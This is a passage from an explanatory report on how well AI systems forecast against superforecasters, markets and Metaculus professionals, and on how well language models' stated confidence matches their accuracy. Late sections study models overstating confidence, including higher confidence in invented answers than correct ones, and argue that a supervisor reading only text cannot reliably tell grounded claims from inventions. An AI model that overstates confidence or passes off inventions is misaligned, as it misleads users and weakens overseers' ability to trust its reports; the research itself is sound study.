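FRI gives similar caveats. It warns that its statistical extrapolation from superforecasts last collected in 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. It has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until those results are out, the claim depends on forecasts made on a single day in 2024.

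### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within about a week in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objected that FRI had compared constantly improving AI systems with a frozen human baseline, and that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment would lose business if clients decided that a cheap AI system was as good, but it also uses AI in its own work and has argued for combining AI with human forecasters.

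Teamwork does help forecasters, as the experiment by Moore and colleagues showed. ForecastBench already includes one benefit of a group, because it uses the median of the human forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that this was unfair to the models, since the median of a crowd usually beats most of its members. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several models. The superforecasters' main disadvantage was that they could not argue with each other or update their forecasts when the news changed.

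Good Judgment also doubts that market questions require much judgement. Two of FRI's examples are whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both.

Its most serious objection is that models may just copy market prices. FRI had itself reported that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. If the leading systems do the same, their scores mostly measure the traders' skill.

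### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

Dominus tried to answer this in August 2026 with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. The analysis covers 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. To estimate how much luck could have affected an entry's average adjusted score, Dominus redrew its questions at random 2,000 times (the bootstrap). Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better.

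These counts allow for the number of tests, because in 527 tests a few entries will look skilled by luck. Dominus used a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Without the correction, two forecasters did beat the market: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that it is fair to read these two results without correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI named its system for topping the same leaderboard, and it may have been there partly through luck on these questions.

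Since Dominus is a pseudonym, the analysis needs checking against FRI's publications. It agrees with them on the source of the questions, the p-values, the use of difficulty-adjusted scores, and the 50-day wait before a new entry joins the main leaderboard. The published index scores also follow from the formula. Dominus reports that FRI confirmed why it scores these entries against the market price. The count of 442, however, is Dominus's own calculation, and the post links to the code so that others can repeat it.

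Dominus's opening claim that 442 entries did worse than "the price they were handed" is poorly worded, because the adjusted score uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. On the questions for which Dominus has both prices, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A model that copied the price it was shown would therefore fall short by about 0.0076 on average, and over thousands of questions that could be enough to place it among the 442. The post also makes a fairer comparison, between the published leaderboard and the score from copying the older price. By that measure, 204 of 273 entries (75%) did no better than copying. This count involves no test of significance, but it supports the weaker conclusion that most entries add nothing to the price and a few probably do.

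Basic models forecast much better when they are given the price. FRI tests its own baseline models with and without the price; these models lack the tools and extra software of the best entries. They score 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would score 70.9, so their adjustments make the forecasts worse.

It is harder to tell whether the best systems copy market prices. In one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of the forecasts are within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, and any competent forecaster would give nearly the same answer to those. Dominus points out that one cannot tell how a system arrived at its forecast from how close the forecast is to a price.

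*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a harsher conclusion from 25 rounds of the same benchmark. It reports that leading models add almost no information beyond the price in an actively traded market, that newer models add no more than older ones, and that superforecasters add at least ten times as much as the models. The superforecaster data again come from the single 2024 round.

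In a separate test, summarised by Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The test covered decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later information out of the model. The AI system did as well as the market but no better. Its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

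Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 rate cut, which the superforecasters gave a 100% chance, the market a chance in the low 90s and the AI system less than 90%. But when a cut happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score, and a forecaster who says 100% will sooner or later be wrong and take a large penalty. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in this example, but it would take a longer record to show that their judgement was better.

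Some AI companies are trying to beat markets with real money. According to the Hindustan Times, the forecasting company FutureSearch had increased a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi by 6% since June 2026. A developer at a rival, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Because that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, it is a poor guide to what such systems usually earn.

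### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison, whose rules it describes in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). In each tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus selects the bots by their performance on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The professionals have three days for each question, see one another's forecasts and can discuss them. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

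These conditions address several of Good Judgment's objections, because the human forecasts are up to date, the forecasters work together, and both the human and the model forecasts are averaged.

For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability), so zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots gave the event 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score about −22.

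| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The professionals won all four quarterly comparisons in 2024 and 2025, three of them by a statistically significant margin, and the bots showed no sign of catching up over that year. The gap then almost disappeared. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave what actually happened a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, while a score of −1.25 means a probability about 1% lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller difference in the latest round, though the change since spring could easily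 be due to chance.

In its July 2026 reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that professionals had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That was correct for the four quarterly tournaments, but the spring and summer results have made it out of date.

Neither of the 2026 results proves that the bots and the professionals are equally accurate. The spring comparison had 99 questions, and its interval runs from a professional lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones, but Metaculus advises against giving these breakdowns much weight, since only nine questions were multiple-choice.

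### What winning the Metaculus Cup means

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Cup is open to everyone and had hundreds of entrants. Its questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship and how much Brent crude oil would cost.

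The Cup's questions are about future events, so leaked answers can't explain the result. But the result is weaker evidence than the team comparison that AI systems forecast better than experts. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and finishing first out of hundreds takes luck as well as skill. The Cup also awards the most points to those who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check every question every day.

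The results from the same summer show how much a ranking depends on who enters. When Metaculus ranked its professionals and the bots as individuals on their shared questions, professionals took the top four places. In the spring they had taken nine of the top ten, although the two teams were nearly level. The individual ranking alone would have given readers the impression that people were far ahead, whereas the Cup would have given the opposite impression.

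Rankings also change between seasons. Preseen's system came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. The author nevertheless thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

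### How the best systems work

Most of these systems are programs that call one or more language models many times. In Cassi's system, a model first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. The system then retrieves current information and filters out anything old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts from what remains, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

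For the ceasefire in the first section, the sub-questions might be the same as a human analyst's, such as whether monitors have arrived, but the program can search more sources. *Telling the Future* describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and watching Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Its author estimates that a model can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. Mantic, a British company, pays for its system to access specialised data behind paywalls.

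Search matters because a model's own knowledge is a weak basis for forecasting. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions, with no search. On the later questions, four versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, modestly better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the overall frequency of Yes. Newer versions did no better than older ones in either of two comparisons, and did slightly worse in one.

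The choice of search service seems to matter less than having one. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search arrangements, and most of the differences were small enough to be noise. Models did better when they reasoned for longer before answering, beating the same models on their standard setting in all eight pairs.

The design of the program around the model has become more important. Metaculus enters its own simple bots in the tournament, which search the web, follow a prompt of about 30 lines and average five forecasts. Following the prompt, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 the best one came 18th out of 173.

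Combining forecasts helps up to a point. Suppose that every forecaster's errors have the same variance σ² and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n forecasts is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance by 36%, and averaging more can cut it by at most 40%. Language models are trained on much the same text and given the same news, so they tend to make the same mistakes. One successful bot includes xAI's Grok because its errors are less like those of the other models. Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals in spring 2026, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12. Peng and colleagues also found that adding more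 models did not consistently improve a forecast. Many systems recalibrate their forecasts as a final step, which the next section covers in its discussion of confidence.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that these gains may come from the search, the averaging or a numerical model inside the system rather than from the language model. In some experiments, removing the language component left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The survey recommends testing each part separately against strong methods that use no language model.

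A good system can be inexpensive. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the summer Cup, estimates it took him under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million.

### Why a backtest can leak the answer

Developers like to test forecasting systems on past events. They give the system a snapshot of old data, compare its forecasts with what happened, change the instructions and run it again. In a live test, they have to wait for the outcomes and accept whatever questions are open. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) offers a set of 287 past questions in nine subject areas as a way to get quick, repeatable results.

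When a model is tested on events that have already happened, search results or training data can give away the answer. Limiting searches to a fixed archive of old articles can prevent leaks through search, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. Telling the model to ignore that knowledge doesn't remove it either.

Li and colleagues' study shows how easy it is to get the dates wrong when testing forecasts. They wanted to separate events that might be in the Claude models' training data from events that came after training. For the later group, they used questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, a date they chose to suit the model with the earliest training cutoff. But they list a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the "future" events in its test may have been in its training data. This doesn't seem to have raised its score, which was about the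 same as the others', and all four Claude models did slightly worse on the older events even though they might have been trained on them.

Repeated tuning on past questions also makes a model look more accurate than it is, even if no information leaks, because a developer who tries 50 versions and keeps the best is choosing partly for luck. For these reasons, live results such as those from ForecastBench and Metaculus deserve more weight than any claim of superhuman accuracy on past events.

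### Would the results hold for an analyst's questions?

The people in these tests are elite forecasters, and most are not analysts in the sense used here. Their Brier scores should not be compared with the Canadian analysts' because the questions were completely different. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is closer to a test against subject experts. It lists forecasts of political events by experts and by three AI systems, but the experts answered only six of the questions, and the page gives no accuracy scores. Mantic's system also made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July.

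The minister's question about a ceasefire also has no market price. FRI's baseline models were almost useless on market questions when they had no price to start from. The Metaculus results suggest that better systems with search do far better, but those bots can also look up related markets, which may not exist for an obscure war.

Analysts also often have to look years ahead, whereas the Metaculus Cup covers about four months and the spring tournament's questions all resolved between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes that people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

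Decision-makers also want to know what will happen if they do something. They might ask a conditional question, such as how likely war is to resume if the monitors leave. In November 2026, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten described conversations with FRI's staff, who had found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems sometimes seemed to misunderstand what a condition was. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. FRI is working on a test that should measure the gap.

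A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead. Suppose the United Nations sends monitors mainly to ceasefires that already look fragile. Ceasefires with monitors may then collapse more often than others, even if every monitor helps. The minister needs to know what effect the monitors have, which can't be learned from the conditional probability alone. One remedy is to take many combinations of circumstances and forecast each one with and without monitors. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but a machine just needs more computing time. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

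Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody can rerun history. FRI is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what follows. This could show whether a system that is good at ordinary forecasts is also good at causal ones, though success in the game wouldn't guarantee success in forecasting a real war.

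Starting from a base rate works well on most questions but may fail when conditions differ from those of the past. Alexander gives the example of AI itself, where leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. He counts this among many underestimates, but also reports a more charitable view, that many of these misses are one mistake about the speed of progress. Either way, an intelligence service most needs a forecast when something unprecedented may be about to happen.

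The tests also leave out much of what analysts know. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which concerns bets on whether company takeovers will go through, argues that general tests ignore professionals' special data, tools and working methods, and may therefore make the models look more ready for use than they are. The criticism applies equally to intelligence work, in which the decisive evidence may be one intercepted call or a source whose honesty is in doubt. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use public questions that public information can help to answer. The earlier comparison of classified and public prediction markets suggests that secrets add less than one might expect on questions of that kind. It provides little evidence about cases in which almost nothing is public, where models could make little use of their ability to read large amounts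 of text.

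## Does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

Like people, recent language models are on average too sure of their answers. In one large test from 2026 they were overconfident by about nine percentage points, and the gap was widest on hard questions. The forecasts in the previous section were probabilities, so their Brier scores already reflect how well calibrated they were. But analysts also ask models factual questions, such as whether an earlier ceasefire in the same war lasted six months. The model's confidence is then a separate estimate of the chance that its answer is right.

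### Four ways to measure confidence

One method calculates a model's confidence from its token probabilities. If the only valid answers are "Yes" and "No", software divides the probability of each by the sum of the two. With 0.72 for "Yes", 0.08 for "No" and the rest spread over other words, the confidence in "Yes" is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 90%. In a variant called P(True), researchers give the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

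The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask how likely its answer is to be right, and it writes a number such as "85%". Anyone with a chatbot can do this, but the model generates that number as text, just as it generates the rest of the answer.

A user can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Six "Yes" answers out of ten give a confidence of 60%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

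The last method needs access to the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, record the activations, and use them to train a small classifier to predict whether the model's answer was right. For a new question, the classifier estimates the probability that the model's answer is right.

These methods can disagree widely. Suppose a model works through the question about the earlier ceasefire, concludes in its reasoning that the ceasefire lasted, and then answers "Yes". The four readings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

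| Method | Confidence in "Yes" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 99% | How predictable "Yes" is once the reasoning has reached it |
| Stated number | 85% | The percentage the model writes when asked |
| Ten repeated answers | 60% | How often fresh reasoning ends in the same answer |
| Classifier | 45% | How often the model was right when its activations looked similar |

Token probabilities can be a poor measure of a model's confidence when it has already written its answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, saw the same effect in forecasts. To measure calibration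 error, they grouped forecasts with similar probabilities and averaged the gap between each group's average forecast and the observed frequency. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the error was 0.119 for stated forecasts and 0.265 for P(True), which is based on token probabilities.

Token probabilities can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the models' typical stated confidence on 2,487 US medical exam questions was between 90% and 100%, and it stayed above 80% whether the answer was right or wrong. The token probabilities were also high, but they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right. Michael and colleagues found little difference in calibration between the two methods for the three models they could check, though stated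 confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that stated confidence is the true test of a model's self-assessment, because other methods require an outside observer to infer the uncertainty. In practice, most analysts can do little more with a chatbot than ask how confident it is, once or several times.

### What post-training does to calibration

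In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large models could partly predict which questions they would get right. The researchers tested this with both P(True) and classifiers trained on activations. A model trained only to predict text may do well at this because its training rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, and in a multiple-choice question the next token is the answer.

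OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training made this kind of calibration worse. Michael and colleagues mention one possible cause. If people who rate a model's replies prefer confident ones, training on their ratings will teach the model to express more confidence, whether or not its answers have improved.

The damage to token probabilities may not extend to stated confidence. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, cite earlier work in which chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Post-training has also changed since 2023, and now often includes reinforcement learning that makes models reason at length before they answer. Models trained this way are among the best calibrated in recent tests, but they differ from other models in too many ways for anyone to attribute their calibration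 to the training alone.

### How recent models do

Michael and colleagues registered their plans in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from law school entrance exams. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them.

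Because these sets differ in more than difficulty, the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

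Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Much of the effect may be statistical. If confidence is only a noisy measure of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. The nine-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a harder set would make the same models look worse. The test also dropped any question that one or more models failed to answer in a usable form. This cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86, and the remaining puzzles may not be typical.

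The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. Their confidence also followed the real probability more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models rounded 91% of their answers to a multiple of 5%, as people tend to do, while the reasoning models rounded 61%.

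In another set, the models judged answers that someone else had supplied, about half of which were deliberately false. They were overconfident here too, accepting too many of the answers. Friedman's officials also tended to believe the statements they saw.

On professional exams, a model's high confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* evaluated four AI systems on 237 exam questions. The systems rated their confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for at least 93% of their answers, including between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers.

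Some papers use "calibrated" to mean only that a forecaster is right more often when more confident. This weaker property is called discrimination, and a forecaster who is always 20 percentage points too confident can still have it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* calls both its models and its human experts calibrated in this sense. It calculates the models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to each of two abstracts.

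### Compared with people

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people and chatbots did the same tasks. The people were Americans recruited online, not analysts, and earned a few cents for accurate answers and estimates.

Two of the studies involved predictions. Over ten weeks of American football, 502 people picked 60.6% of the winners and estimated that they had picked 58.7%. ChatGPT picked 66.4% and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard picked 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. But each chatbot made its predictions only once a week, so the chatbot samples are small. For nine Oscar categories, people expected an average of 4.29 correct picks and got 3.65. Gemini, Bard's successor, expected an average of 6.13 and got the same.

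In the other three studies, participants estimated their scores before and after the task. They guessed what 20 sketches showed, answered 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, or answered 30 questions about an unnamed university whose data were not online. The table shows how far the average participant's estimate was from their actual score, before and after:

| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
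|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72* | 4.84 → 4.28* |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42* | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

\* Change not statistically significant.

Before the task, the models' estimates were significantly closer than people's in six of the ten comparisons and further off in three. After it, they were significantly closer in three and further off in four. Gemini had the worst result, recognising fewer than one of 20 sketches on average but afterwards estimating that it had recognised 14.

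*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an early poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie on the football, Oscar and sketch studies, concluded that models' self-assessments get worse after a task, which suggested that models don't learn from doing it. The later studies support this only in part. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved, but Claude Haiku improved both times and Claude Sonnet improved on the trivia. People improved significantly only on the sketches, and after the trivia they became so underconfident that their average estimate was lower than the score expected from tossing a coin. These results suggest that learning from the task varies between models and is unreliable in people.

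ChatGPT's errors were also more consistent in direction than people's. Before the trivia, people's estimates were too low by only 0.37 questions on average, but the typical estimate was off by 3.5, because some people guessed too high and others too low. ChatGPT's estimates were too high by 3.33 on average and typically off by 3.39, so nearly all its errors were overestimates. Averaging over many people would therefore remove most of the error, while averaging over many runs of ChatGPT would remove almost none.

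Neither people nor models were good at telling which of their own answers were right on the trivia. Mandel and Barnes used a measure of discrimination on which guessing scores 50%. People scored 50% on the trivia, and the models scored between 48% and 65%. Both did better on the sketches, where people scored 79%, ChatGPT 76% and Gemini 74%.

Cash and colleagues suggest that models and people might differ because people base their confidence partly on features of the question and partly on the experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind. A model can learn from its training text which kinds of question are hard, but it presumably has no such experience.

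Moran and Whiting's results fit that account. They asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict, before attempting each question in six tests, whether they could answer it. For each pair of models, they then looked at the questions on which one answered yes and the other no. If confidence reflected a model's own abilities, the model that answered yes should have done better on those questions. It did only very slightly better, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for some models being better overall. A Claude model's answer predicted Gemini's success about as well as Claude's.

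Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models solved the problem before saying whether they could. A yes or no given in advance is also a crude measure of confidence, and a percentage given after answering might contain more information. Still, the study suggests that an analyst who asks two models the same question can't assume the more confident one is more likely to be right.

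### Correcting the numbers

Some remedies need no record of past performance. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models were significantly less overconfident on two standard knowledge tests when they rated their confidence on a question first and answered it in a separate step. Averaging repeated forecasts also helps. When Dai and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for each forecast ten times and took the mean, its Brier score fell from 0.158 to 0.143.

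Most other remedies learn from resolved cases. Platt scaling, the most common, fits an S-shaped curve that turns a model's raw probability p into a corrected one. In the version that works with log-odds, the corrected probability is

1 / (1 + e^−(A × ln(p/(1 − p)) + B))

A and B are the values that best fit past outcomes. When B is zero, the formula is the same as Mandel and Barnes's for the Canadian forecasts, with A in place of a. Correcting overconfidence requires an A below 1. If A is 0.6 and B is zero, a forecast of 95% becomes 85%.

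Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The 0.016 gain is about as large as superforecasters' lead over the best model on ForecastBench before July 2026, although the questions were different.

Platt scaling makes the same correction to every 80% forecast, whatever the question. Dai and colleagues built a more flexible calibrator, a small language model that reads the question along with another model's forecast. It outputs a combination of beta distributions over the plausible probabilities. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. Friedman and Zeckhauser make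 a similar point, that the same estimate can come from a rigorous study or have no evidence behind it.

Outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator how wide the range should be, because each event happens only once or not at all. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket. They used 7,824 questions for training and tested the result on 1,614 later ones, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. These are the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4:

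| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 72.3% |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 72.3% |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 73.2% |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 74.2% |

Platt scaling accounted for 0.017 of the total improvement of 0.021. It left discrimination unchanged because it does not change the order of the forecasts. The human crowd scored 0.061, far better than any of these scores, though the crowd had access to news that appeared after the model's training.

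Forecasts had larger errors when the calibrator's spread was wider. When the researchers instead asked the original models how confident they were in their forecasts, the answers bore little relation to the errors.

A third approach changes the model itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model might get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Developers can subtract a Brier penalty. If the model's chance of being right is a and it states a confidence of c, its expected reward is then

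a − [a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²] = a² − (c − a)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, a. That maximum is a², which increases with a, so the model is rewarded for accuracy as well as honest confidence. The Brier penalty alone would not be enough, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence.

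OpenForecaster, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B, was trained in this general way, with rewards for both accuracy and Brier score. On Dai and colleagues' test questions, its Brier score was 0.157, down from 0.185 for the original model. Platt scaling of the original did slightly better, at 0.151, without retraining. But retraining also improved discrimination, from 63.3% to 66.3%, and Platt scaling of the retrained model lowered the Brier score to 0.141.

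All these corrections depend on past cases that resemble the new one. Dai and colleagues tested theirs on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market not used in training. Platt scaling made Qwen3-32B worse, raising its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251, which is no better than always saying 50%. The calibrator lowered the original score to 0.228. OpenForecaster still beat its original model, but a larger model trained by reinforcement learning on 5,120 questions from news articles scored 0.258, worse than its original model's 0.238.

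An intelligence service that wanted to correct a model's forecasts about ceasefires would therefore need a scored record of that model's forecasts on similar conflicts. The calibrator would also need human forecasts of the same events, and reinforcement learning would require access to the model's weights and thousands of questions. A new version may make different errors, so the service would have to recheck the correction after each upgrade. It could build the record faster from past ceasefires, but the model may already have been exposed to the outcomes.

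### Words instead of numbers

When a model writes "likely" instead of "70%", the reader has to guess the number. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the numbers that models attach to 17 probability expressions with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from people's for 12 of the expressions. Estimates from its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5, differed significantly for 11.

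People's median probability estimates matched GPT-4's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". They differed by 10 percentage points for "probable" and "unlikely", and by 15 for "likely". Misreading a well-calibrated forecast by 15 points adds 0.0225 to its expected Brier score, which is more than Platt scaling improved the Metaculus bots' scores. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between questions asked in English and Chinese.

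Tang and colleagues also tested the reverse task, choosing words of probability to describe data. In one question, they gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and had it choose whether another specimen from the same population was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Its choices were better than random on all four measures of consistency but far from perfect. It sometimes kept the same word when the probability in the question changed.

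These models are several generations old, so the exact differences may no longer hold. People also disagree with one another about what such words mean, as Kent found with his colleagues. Mandel and Irwin recommend that human analysts print the number, which is even easier with a model because the user can ask for it. The number can still be badly calibrated, but nobody has to interpret it.

### Can a reader tell from the text alone?

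Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that stated confidence can't solve the problem of telling answers that depend on evidence about the world from plausible inventions. They claim to prove that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell them apart.

The first proof uses a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded. In one possible world the study exists, and in another it doesn't. A model counts as honest if, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it answers correctly when there is a correct answer and declines when there isn't. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its response probabilities are the same in both. It therefore can't be honest in both when ε is below 0.5, because its probabilities of answering correctly and declining would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than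 1.

The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than claimed. The proof assumes the model is identical in both worlds, but a model trained in a world where the study exists may well have read about it. The definition of honesty also doesn't allow for answers such as "there is probably no such study", which is what a calibrated analyst without a library would say. The proof rules out being certain and right in both worlds, which calibration doesn't require.

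In Mason and Anand's second proof, the model can look things up, but some of its claims would take the supervisor too much effort to check. True and invented claims of this kind look the same to the supervisor and earn the same reward, so training can't teach the model to make the true ones and withhold the invented ones. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. The argument is sound for claims that nobody ever checks, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn from claims that are easy to check and apply the lesson to the others.

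Their experiment used 200 questions, half of them designed to provoke invented answers, and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models stated higher confidence in their inventions than in their correct answers. On the measure where chance gives 50%, stated confidence scored between 28% and 36%. It was still useful, because a supervisor who read it in reverse would score between 64% and 72%. Answer length alone scored 63%, since inventions tended to be longer, so the text did contain evidence about which answers were grounded. Moran and Whiting found something similar. In three of their six tests, a simple classifier that used surface features of models' reasoning predicted success better than the typical model's own yes or no.

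The reversal may be limited to small models and trick questions. In Michael and colleagues' tests, which also included much larger models, higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

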